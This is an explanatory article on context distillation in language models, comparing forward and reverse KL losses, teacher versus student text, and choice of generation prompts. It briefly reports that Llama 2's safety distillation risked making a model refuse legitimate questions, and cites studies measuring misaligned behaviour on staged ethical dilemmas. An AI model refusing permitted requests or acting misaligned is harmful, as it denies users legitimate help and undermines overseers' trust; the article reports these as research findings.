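# Loss and sampling choices in context distillation

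## What context distillation is and the three choices it leaves open

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. If a developer has written instructions that make a model more careful, more concise or better at some task, context distillation trains their effect into the model so that the developer can leave them out.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. Logits are the raw scores from which it computes these probabilities. To produce a response, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Anything earlier in the text can shift the probabilities, so developers can influence the response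 with a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's message and usually hidden from the user. Fine-tuning instead changes the model itself. Further training on chosen examples adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine the probabilities, which affects how it handles every later input.

System prompts take compute to process. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, quote one from an early version of ChatGPT that repeats an instruction to be concise, and point out that an unoptimised service would reprocess it for each of millions of queries a day. A long prompt also uses up room in the context window, which limits how much text a model can take in at once.

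Context distillation trains a student model, which does not see some context, to resemble a teacher model that does. The context can be a system prompt, a document, a set of worked examples or a hint. Suppose a developer's system prompt includes the instruction "If you are not sure of something, say so, and say how sure you are", and a user asks when the railway station in some small town opened. Without the prompt, the model might put a probability of 0.80 on starting with "The", leading to a flat statement of a year, and 0.05 on "I", as in "I'm not certain, but". With the prompt, those probabilities might be 0.25 and 0.60. (These numbers are invented.) Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities or its responses without the prompt resemble the teacher's with it. When teacher and student start from the same weights, as they often do, the context is the only difference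 between them at the start of training.

### The two founding methods

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the technique under this name in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their context was a 4,600-word prompt, and they wanted its effect without its length. The prompt consisted of 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

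Fine-tuning a model on the prompt itself makes the prompt more likely, whereas prompting gives the distribution of what follows it. In their toy example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that same list learns that such lists are common, so it will continue the count once a text has started it, but it will not predict that a new text opens with 64.

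So they trained the student on a different loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

*C* is the context, *X* a passage of text, *p*₀ the initial model and *p*_θ the student. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At a single position in the text it equals

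$$\sum_{v} p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two models agree on every token. The teacher's probabilities do the weighting, which makes this the forward KL: the penalty is heaviest where the teacher finds a token likely and the student does not. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL, which penalises a student for tokens that the teacher would avoid. At the first word of the railway answer, either version has its minimum at 0.60 for "I" and 0.25 for "The", with every other token at the teacher's value too.

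The passages *X* came from a large corpus, not from either model. Half of the corpus was generic pretraining text, and half was questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, with the answers marked as the assistant's. The researchers put the prompt before each passage, ran their largest model (52 billion parameters) on the combined text, and stored the log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each position. They grouped all other tokens into one extra category, so the student had 51 numbers to match at each position. They then fine-tuned models of every size on this one set of stored numbers, so only the largest student started with the same weights as its teacher.

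The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many, but not all, of the evaluations, including about 200 handwritten comparisons in which a model had to favour the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. At the larger sizes, the two methods also produced similarly toxic sentence completions. The drop in toxicity relative to the plain model is harder to interpret, because the researchers asked only the prompted and distilled models for non-toxic completions. Contractors who conversed with pairs of models preferred the prompted one to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss. Much of distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt disappeared when the researchers supplied two example conversations at test time.

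The following year Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the idea into a general recipe. The developer supplies a collection 𝒟 of task inputs, a template *T*_teacher that surrounds each input with full instructions, a sparser template *T*_student, and an extractor *f* that keeps only part of the teacher's output. The student then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\Big[\log P_{\theta}\big(f(y)\mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

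Context distillation draws an input, has the instructed teacher respond, extracts the part of the response that matters, and trains a student that sees only the sparse template to make that part more likely. The extractor is optional. In one experiment, a small teacher model added numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy by writing out the steps, and the extractor kept only the final sums for training the student. The student's accuracy at answering directly, without steps, rose from 0% to 95%. In another experiment, the extractor left the responses whole and the student's template contained no instructions. Averaged over ten language tasks, the student's score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher.

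Taken literally, the formula describes training on sampled text, where the student learns from one observed token per position. Snell and colleagues considered this but decided against it because it discards the teacher's probabilities for every other token and makes the updates noisy. Instead, they minimised a token-level KL divergence along the teacher's response. To save memory, they estimated the teacher's probabilities from 100 tokens drawn at each position. For the railway question, one sampled response might contribute a single "I", while 100 draws would contribute roughly sixty of "I" and twenty-five of "The", a fair approximation of the teacher's distribution.

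The two papers state different losses but differ less in practice, because both matched probabilities, using different approximations. They differ more in their text, which came from a corpus in 2021 and from the instructed teacher in 2022. Later summaries tend to blur this difference. Mu and colleagues describe both as fine-tuning on synthetic data sampled from the prompted model, which fits neither very well. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups earlier methods as forward KL on a fixed dataset, which is accurate but leaves out who wrote the dataset.

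### Loss, text and prompts

A trainer who sets out to distil a context has three decisions to make, and they are separable. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish what the student should predict at a given point in a text from where that text comes from. With the user's input written separately, a version of their general formula for context distillation is

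$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t}),\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here *c* is the context, *x* is a user's input, *y* is a response, and *y*_{<t} is the part of the response before position *t*. The trainer chooses *D*, the measure of disagreement between teacher and student; μ, the source of the responses; and 𝒟, the generation prompts, which are the user inputs on which teacher and student are compared.

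The simplest loss trains on sampled text and needs only the teacher's responses. Logit matching needs the teacher's probabilities. It has forward and reverse versions, and can cover the full vocabulary or only the *k* most likely tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a lighter variant in which the teacher scores only the token the student sampled. This variant was the most common in earlier on-policy work.

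Training is off-policy if the text comes from the teacher or a corpus, and on-policy if the current student generates it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play, where the moves are excellent but a novice seldom reaches those positions. On-policy distillation is more like having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

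On-policy training and reverse KL are separate choices, though researchers often treat them as one, partly because prominent methods combine them. In the method of Ye and colleagues, for example, the student responds without the context, and the loss is the reverse KL to a teacher that has it. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) instead defines a single forward-KL loss and applies it to text from the teacher or from the student. The separation between loss and sampling also matters for off-policy training. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues sampled answers about a document at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and accepted that some passages would be garbled. This did little harm because the targets were the teacher's probabilities at each position, which can still favor a sensible continuation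 after garbled text. Training directly on the sampled tokens would have made every garbled token a target.

The choice of generation prompts already mattered in *Llama 2* (2023), which placed a safety instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial requests, sampled responses, and fine-tuned the model on those responses with the instruction removed. *Llama 2* used only adversarial requests because doing the same with ordinary helpful ones could make the model worse and lead it to refuse legitimate questions. Even for adversarial requests, it used a new response only if a separate scoring model rated it above the original response.

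| Method | Loss | Who writes the text | Generation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Forward KL, top 50 tokens plus a remainder | Fixed corpus | None as such: web text and Stack Exchange questions |
| Snell and colleagues | Forward KL, estimated from 100 draws per position | Teacher | Task inputs, many of them model-written |
| *Llama 2* | Training on sampled text | Teacher, filtered by a scoring model | Adversarial requests |
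| Kujanpää and colleagues | Forward KL, full vocabulary | The model itself or a larger one, at high temperature | Model-written questions about a document |
| Ye and colleagues | Reverse KL, student's top *k* tokens | Student | Maths problems, text games, medical and safety questions |

### Disposition and surface output

Suppose one of these procedures has distilled the candour prompt into the student, which now answers the railway question with "I'm not certain, but". The student may have learned to signal doubt when it has grounds for doubt, or it may have learned an opening phrase for questions about dates. Here, a disposition is a tendency that shows on inputs unlike the training inputs. Surface output is wording, style or answers that the student reproduces on inputs like the training inputs. Both terms describe behaviour and don't depend on any view of what goes on inside the model.

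Askell and colleagues made a similar distinction about honesty in 2021. They wanted an assistant that is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and wrote that imitating the responses of a seemingly humble and honest expert would not be enough. Thinking Machines describe a corresponding risk in off-policy distillation, where a student can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

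Testing the student on new topics, in new formats and under pressure helps to tell the two apart. If all the generation prompts were about history, one test is whether the student flags doubt about a drug interaction or a point of tax law. A spreadsheet has no natural place for the familiar phrase, so an assistant filling one in would have to mark a doubtful figure in some other way. To apply pressure, a user might demand a straight answer or insist on a wrong date. OpenAI researchers used tests of this general sort after training models by reinforcement learning to show traits such as honesty, checking the results on independently built evaluations and under adversarial steering.

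The fourth is to put the context back. If the student has absorbed the candour prompt, restoring it should change little. The usual training doesn't guarantee this, because the standard on-policy loss constrains only the student's behaviour without the context, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Context Returns*.

Each of these tests needs the prompted teacher as a reference. If the teacher also accepts a wrong date when a user insists on it, a student that does so has copied the teacher faithfully, and the problem is the prompt. The original model without the prompt is a useful second reference, because some of the student's candour may have been present before distillation.

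Equal scores on training-like inputs cannot distinguish the two kinds of student, because both produce the same text on those inputs. If every history question in training was a hard one, "hedge when unsure" and "hedge on history questions" yield identical responses and an identical loss. Snell and colleagues saw nearly the same effect in an experiment. They trained students to link four tasks with index numbers, so that an index alone would stand in for a task's instructions, then shuffled the links and trained again. One student met each index only alongside inputs from its own task, while the other met each index with inputs from all four. With the right index, they scored 68% and 70%. The researchers then supplied the wrong index, which should make a student that uses the index do badly at the input's usual task. The second student's score fell to 16%, but the first still scored 61%,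 because it had mostly learned to recognise the inputs and ignore the index.

In a larger example from Anthropic's safety training, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses to staged ethical dilemmas with extra instructions in the system prompt, then removed those instructions before training. This is context distillation by training on sampled text. On a test built from similar dilemmas, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to about 3%, and fell further with more data. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, brought the same improvement on that test, and the resulting model did better than the first on a broader automated audit. The comparison does not isolate the cause of this difference, because the second dataset had different prompts and a model also rewrote its responses.

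Even the same fine-tuning data can produce different dispositions. Anthropic researchers first trained each model on a different specification of values, then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. On unrelated subjects such as art and transportation, each model then favoured the values in its own specification. The effects of training can also fail to carry over to new settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but not in more realistic chat and agent evaluations.

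## What the mathematics says about each loss and each source of text

When the teacher generates the text, the average losses for training on sampled text and for logit matching differ only by a constant, so in principle both methods train the same student.

Take one position in a response that the teacher wrote with the context in view. Let $p_T(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ there, and $p_\theta(v)$ the student's probability without the context. If the teacher drew $v$, training on sampled text gives the student a loss of $-\log p_\theta(v)$. Averaging over the tokens that the teacher might have drawn gives

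$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(v)\big]=\underbrace{\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_\theta(v)}}_{\text{forward KL}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_T(v)\Big)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}}$$

This follows from expanding the logarithm of the ratio, because the terms in $\log p_T$ cancel. Entropy measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. It does not depend on the student's weights, so it adds nothing to the gradient that training uses to update them. The two losses therefore have the same gradient and are minimized by the same weights.

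In the railway example, the teacher gave 0.60 to "I" and 0.25 to "The", and the untrained student gave them 0.05 and 0.80. If we treat the remaining 0.15 as one token on which the two models agree, the student's average loss on sampled text is 2.14 (using natural logarithms), of which 1.20 is forward KL and 0.94 is entropy. Training can remove the forward KL, but even a perfect student has a loss of 0.94, because it cannot predict which token the teacher will draw. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that in ordinary training, a fine-tuned model's entropy likewise ends up equal to the loss it was trained to minimise.

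Thinking Machines rely on this identity when they treat training on sampled responses and on full distributions as two ways to optimize the same objective. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on teacher samples as a Monte Carlo form of forward KL, meaning that it estimates an exact average from random samples. Unlimited, unaltered responses to a set of prompts would therefore contain as much information about the teacher's tendencies on those prompts as the teacher's probabilities do. If one method passes on a tendency better in practice, the cause must be limited data, how the trainer sampled or selected the text, or the course of training.

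### Finite samples, temperature and filtering

Suppose the teacher gives an opening token a probability of 1%, and the trainer draws 100 responses to the same prompt. There is a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance that none of the responses starts with that token. There is also a 26% chance that at least two do, which makes the token at least twice as frequent in the data as it should be. Logit matching gives the student a target of 1% every time. The difference matters most for rare behaviours, such as an occasional refusal. It shrinks when many prompts can lead to the same behaviour, because the token should appear about 100 times in 10,000 responses to different prompts, and the student can learn from all of those examples together.

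Sampling also makes each update noisier. For one drawn token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of $v$ is $p_\theta(v)-1$ if the teacher drew $v$, and $p_\theta(v)$ otherwise. The average is $p_\theta(v)-p_T(v)$, as in logit matching, but the variance is $p_T(v)(1-p_T(v))$. For "I" in the railway example, the average is −0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.49. As the student approaches the teacher, the average shrinks to zero but the standard deviation stays at 0.49. Larger batches or a lower learning rate can average out this noise.

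When a student trains on sampled tokens, repeated epochs, or passes over the same data, change what it learns. On the first pass, each token is a fresh draw from the teacher. After that, the dataset is a fixed list, and the loss is lowest for a student that gives a probability of 1 to the listed token at each position. Under logit matching, the loss at those positions is lowest when the student matches the teacher's distribution, however many times the trainer repeats them, although the student can still overfit to the particular passages. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes a teacher's probabilities as a regulariser that reduces variance but adds some bias. That trade-off concerns students whose real task is to predict the correct label, whereas the goal in context distillation is to match the teacher's probabilities.

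Trainers often alter the sampling too. Dividing every logit by a temperature γ raises each probability to the power 1/γ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, an 80/20 split becomes about 94/6 (0.64 against 0.04 before rescaling), and a student trained on enough of that text will learn the 94/6 split. At the same temperature, a token with a probability of 1% falls to about 1 in 10,000 if a single alternative holds the other 99%. Rules that exclude unlikely tokens can remove it altogether. With logit matching, the student's targets remain 80/20 even on low-temperature text, unless the trainer sharpens them as well.

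Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these effects while distilling a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion. They normally used a temperature of 0.5 for both the teacher's text and its target probabilities. At the lower of two learning rates, raising only the temperature of the text to 1.0 changed the score on medical questions from 68.2% to 68.0% for a student trained with forward KL. With reverse KL on teacher text, the same change raised the score from 5.7% to 27.0%, though results varied widely between runs.

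Filtering has a similar effect on sampled text. If the teacher hedges in 60% of its answers and a filter removes half of those and nothing else, only 43% of the remaining answers contain hedging, and a student fine-tuned on them learns to hedge at that rate. Logit matching on the remaining answers would still train the student's first token toward the teacher's original probabilities. This helps preserve a wanted tendency when the filter is poor, but it also weakens a good filter, because the student still learns how likely the teacher was to begin the kind of response that the filter removed.

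### Whose text each divergence needs

A response contains many positions, and the text leading up to each one depends on who wrote it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between teacher and student is a sum over positions:

$$\log\frac{P_T(y\mid c,x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p_T(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

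Now average both sides over responses that the teacher writes. The left side becomes the forward KL between whole responses. On the right, the teacher has written every prefix $y_{<t}$, and averaging over the next token gives the token-level forward KL at that prefix. Reversing the ratio and averaging over the student's responses gives the other direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_\theta)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P_T}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

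$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_T)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T)\big]$$

Sequence-level forward KL therefore needs teacher text, and sequence-level reverse KL needs student text. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the same decomposition for reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty keeps a model close to a reference model. A trainer who writes the loss one token at a time can still use forward KL on student text or reverse KL on teacher text, and Zhao and colleagues point out that each combination resembles an older method. Forward KL on student text, for example, is ordinary fine-tuning on the student's own writing with the teacher's probabilities as labels. These mixed losses are also zero when the two models agree, but neither equals a divergence between whole responses. Piskorz and colleagues note that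 in most implementations even the matched pairs do not exactly equal the sequence-level divergences, because dividing each response's loss by its length changes how much responses of different lengths count.

On-policy training has a further complication. The student's weights affect the probabilities that the loss compares, and they also affect which text the student writes. If $D_t$ is the divergence at position $t$, the full gradient is

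$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta D_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)\Big]$$

Most on-policy methods treat the sampled text as fixed and drop the last term, called the score-function or policy-gradient term, which accounts for a token's effect on later tokens. Suppose the student starts its railway answer with "The", and this leads it to state a year, where its predictions differ sharply from the teacher's. The remaining gradient penalises "The" only for the difference at "The", and penalises the year separately. The dropped term would also penalise "The" for leading to the difference at the year.

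On-policy distillation of language models goes back mainly to two papers from June 2023, which treat this term differently. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, proposed generalised knowledge distillation:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{fixed data}}\big[D(p_T\|p_\theta)(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim P_\theta}\big[D(p_T\|p_\theta)(y\mid x)\big]$$

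Here λ is the share of training text that the student writes, and $D$ can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend. An earlier method, ImitKD, used forward KL on a mix of student text and a fixed dataset, but did not try student text alone. Agarwal and colleagues do not differentiate through the sampling, which they say makes training stable and computationally efficient. They also assume that the student can already write well enough for the teacher to give useful feedback, and all their students first had supervised fine-tuning.

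Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimised the sequence-level reverse KL and kept the whole gradient. They split it into a single-step part, which they computed exactly, and a long-term part, which weights each token by the teacher-to-student log-ratios over the rest of the response. The long-term part was noisy and favoured short responses so strongly that students could learn to output nothing. Some students, especially small ones, also produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. To control these problems, Gu and colleagues normalised for length and sampled from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities.

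Thinking Machines dropped the long-term part because they found no benefit from including later tokens. They also call reverse KL "unhackable", on the grounds that a low value always means behaviour that the teacher assigns high probability to. But in mid-training, high teacher probability doesn't guarantee good text, as the repeated phrases in *MiniLLM* show. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a teacher may well assign high probability to a third repetition.

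### Full-vocabulary, top-k and sampled-token estimates

Computing a divergence exactly requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 1,000 tokens, that is 100 million pairs of probabilities. *KL for a KL* (2026) notes that the exact computation removes all randomness due to the choice of token at a given prefix. Zhao and colleagues reduced memory use by writing code that streams through the vocabulary and keeps only running totals.

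A top-*k* estimate covers the *k* most likely tokens. Discarding the rest biases the estimate because those tokens carry some of the probability, as *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. One fix is to put the remaining probability in a single bucket, as Askell and colleagues did. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does the same for reverse KL and reports worse performance without the bucket, even though the bucket contributes little to the total divergence. The bucket still hides differences among the tokens inside it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead draws one token at random from outside the top *k* and uses a correction term, which gives an unbiased estimate of both the divergence and its gradient.

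The result also depends on whether the trainer uses the teacher's top *k* tokens or the student's. Askell and colleagues used the teacher's, which would include tokens for any new behaviour that the prompt made likely. Ye and colleagues used the student's, which can leave out the token that the prompt was meant to introduce.

The cheapest estimate uses only the token that the student wrote. For reverse KL, the gradient estimate at a position is

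$$\big(\log p_\theta(y_t)-\log p_T(y_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t)$$

This estimate has the right average at a given prefix. According to the variance formula in *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026), its noise depends on how widely the log-ratio varies across the tokens the student might have drawn. If the models agree on every token, the log-ratio is always zero and the noise disappears. This is an advantage over training on sampled teacher text, where the noise remains even for a perfect student.

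An implementation can easily get this gradient wrong by differentiating $\log p_\theta(y_t)-\log p_T(y_t)$ directly. The average of this log-ratio under the student is the reverse KL, but its gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t)$, which doesn't depend on the teacher and averages to zero under the student because the student's probabilities always sum to 1. Treating the log-ratio as a fixed reward avoids this error, and so does differentiating half its square. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses half the square, which is a biased estimate of the reverse KL but has the right gradient on average.

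### How each loss treats a token the student never writes

A language model turns its logits $z_v$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_\theta(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating the two divergences gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_\theta)}{\partial z_v}=p_\theta(v)-p_T(v)$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_T)}{\partial z_v}=p_\theta(v)\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_T)\Big]$$

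A negative value means that training raises the token's logit. The forward gradient is the difference between the two probabilities. The reverse gradient has the student's probability as a factor, so it is close to zero for a token that the student almost never uses.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", railway example | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.16 |
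| "The", railway example | 0.80 | 0.25 | +0.55 | +0.29 |
| Behaviour new to the student | 0.000001 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.000014 |
| Behaviour the prompt rules out | 0.5 | 0.000001 | +0.5 | +3.5 |

(The last two rows assume that a single other token takes the remaining probability.)

For the new behaviour, the forward KL gradient is about 36,000 times as large as the reverse KL gradient. A sampled-token estimate doesn't help, because the student would write the token only about once in a million attempts. Over 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that the token never appears. So on-policy training with reverse KL can fail to find a behaviour that the student never tries, even when the teacher would choose it half the time. Thinking Machines likewise write that fine-tuning adds support for new tokens, while reverse KL works within the support the student already has.

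With forward KL, on-policy training can escape this. The gradient of −0.5 applies wherever the prefix occurs, whatever the source of the text, so the student quickly starts to use the new token. It can learn what should come next only once its own text contains that token. Piskorz and colleagues saw an extreme version of this progression when the student's text began far from anything the teacher would write. Early in training, forward KL fell to a low value while student and teacher were both choosing almost at random from the whole vocabulary. By the sampling identity, forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, and here it was a small difference between two very large numbers. The teacher's guidance became informative at the first few positions, then at later ones as the earlier text improved. A falling KL on student text is therefore weak evidence that the text is good.

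In the last row of the table, where the student says something that the prompt forbids, reverse KL has the advantage. Its gradient grows without limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero, while the forward KL gradient can never exceed 1. This suggests that the right loss depends on the prompt. Reverse KL on student text suits instructions that remove something the student already does, such as "never guess a dosage", but not instructions that add something, such as opening with an unusual phrase. A new name for the model could be another addition of this kind, and at least one attempt to distil an identity has failed.

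Piskorz and colleagues use the bounded gradient to prove that two sources of text that give similar probabilities to every response also produce similar forward-KL updates on average. The updates differ by at most a constant times the distance between the sources, and the constant depends on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. No bound of this form exists for reverse KL, because a rare prefix can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient. The theorem covers one update and does not directly apply to the finished student, but their experiments on an arithmetic puzzle agree with it. They varied the text gradually from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. At the lower learning rate, accuracy under forward KL changed by only 5.2 percentage points across the range, whereas reverse KL did much worse on teacher-like text.

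### Compounding error

The usual argument for on-policy training comes from imitation learning, the study of how a program can learn to act by watching an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that acts for $T$ steps. It disagrees with the expert with probability ε, measured on situations that the *expert* gets into. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

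$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. The square arises because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can put the learner in situations that it never saw in training, where it might go wrong at every remaining step. For a language model, a step is a token and the situation is the text so far. With 500 tokens and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 250 out of a possible 500. Some problems do show growth of this kind.

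If the learner instead has error rate ε on the situations that it gets into *itself*, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$, the example's extra cost falls from 250 to 0.5. $u$ is small when the model can still correct its error, such as a wrong date, in the next sentence. But if one bad token ruins a response beyond repair, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which removes the advantage.

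Ross and colleagues reach this second situation with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels what it should have done at each step, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. Their guarantee assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. Even then, it is only a guarantee that some learner in the series will do nearly as well as the best available one. The theorem motivates on-policy distillation but does not fully cover it, because neural networks do not have convex losses and on-policy distillation usually trains on fresh text without keeping the old.

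Later theory also weakens the case against teacher text. Ross and colleagues count disagreements, but fine-tuning on sampled text uses the logarithmic loss, $-\log p_\theta$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses that loss, assuming that the learner can copy the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert is deterministic, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with length, and on-policy methods cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions. If the expert chooses at random, as a language model does when it samples, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, but growth is linear again under a condition similar to a small $u$. In the paper's text-generation tests, length made little difference overall, although the results were less clean than in games and simulated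 robotics.

The assumption that the student can copy the teacher is more plausible in context distillation than when a small model imitates a large one, though a shared architecture does not guarantee that it holds. Foster and colleagues also say that on-policy training probably helps in practice for reasons their assumptions leave out. Zhao and colleagues' maths experiments partly fit the older argument. Training on student text raised average accuracy by 1.8 points across all matched comparisons, and by 3.55 points when the training responses were up to 4,096 tokens long.

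### Mode-seeking when teacher and student share weights

The case for reverse KL is that it is mode-seeking, meaning that it favors matching a peak (a mode) of the target distribution over covering the whole distribution. *MiniLLM* illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. With forward KL, the curve has to cover every peak, so it is wide and puts much of its probability between them, where the target has very little. With reverse KL, the curve fits a main peak and leaves out the rest. By the same argument, a small language model trained with forward KL will spread its probability over more kinds of response than it can model, and so write things that the teacher never would.

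That argument applies only if the student is too limited to fit the teacher. If the student can match the teacher at every prefix and training finds the exact minimum, both divergences reach zero for the same student, so the choice between them makes no difference. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that these conditions rarely hold because vocabularies are large and the student has less capacity than the teacher. In context distillation, the two often have the same capacity. Ye and colleagues justify reverse KL partly by the student's limited capacity, but the two models were the same size in their experiments on consolidating experience. Exact optimisation is still unrealistic, since those runs lasted only 50 steps. For models with shared weights, the gradients are therefore a better guide to how the losses differ than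 the bell curve is.

Even when the student and teacher share weights, the student is limited because it does not see the context. This need not matter with one fixed system prompt. But if a trainer uses a different hint or document for each input, the student cannot tell which one the teacher had. Suppose a question appears equally often with two hints, and the teacher assigns an answer a probability of 0.99 with one and 0.50 with the other. No student can match both. If there is one alternative answer, the student minimizes forward KL by assigning the plain average, about 0.75. It minimizes reverse KL by assigning a rescaled geometric mean, about 0.91, because the hint that almost rules out the alternative counts for more. Mode-seeking here comes from missing information, so a larger student would have the same problem.

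In experiments where the student is smaller than the teacher, reverse KL narrows the student's output. Agarwal and colleagues found that summaries became less diverse as the loss moved from forward to reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues, who distilled models of 4 and 8 billion parameters into one of 0.6 billion, found that reverse KL on long responses brought the student's entropy close to zero and often pushed response lengths towards the limit.

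One experiment by Piskorz and colleagues is a kind of context distillation. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher a correct worked example and an instruction to speak only Spanish. The 1.5-billion-parameter student received neither. After training on science questions, students answered almost entirely in Spanish under three of the four combinations of loss and text. With reverse KL on student text, they mostly continued in English. The researchers suggest that once a response has begun in English, even a teacher told to use Spanish assigns a high probability to an English continuation, so the student can match the teacher without switching. If so, the instruction affects the teacher's predictions mainly at the start of the response, where reverse KL gives little weight to a Spanish word that the student would hardly ever choose.

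Piskorz and colleagues present this as a way to keep a teacher's incidental style out of the student. If the Spanish instruction had been the point of the prompt, the same result would have been a failure. A student can match its teacher fairly well on responses it generates itself and still miss the prompt's most visible instruction.

### Behaviour away from the generation prompts

A low loss limits how much the student's behaviour can differ from the teacher's on the generation prompts. If the KL between whole responses averages $K$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the frequency of any behaviour differs between teacher and student by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ on average. With $K=0.02$, that is at most 10 percentage points. But training code usually reports the average KL per token. A value of 0.02 per token over 500 tokens adds up to 10, at which point the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

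There is no such guarantee for other prompts. If every generation prompt is about history, a student that is candid only about history can reach zero loss, and so can one that is candid about everything. This is true whichever divergence and whichever model's text the trainer uses. On-policy training does not help, because the student is still responding to history questions. Which of these students training produces depends on how the network generalises from its starting weights. A theorem about shared initialisation covers one idealised case, but none of these losses requires candour to extend to tax law. For the loss to measure candour about tax, the trainer has to include tax questions among the generation prompts.

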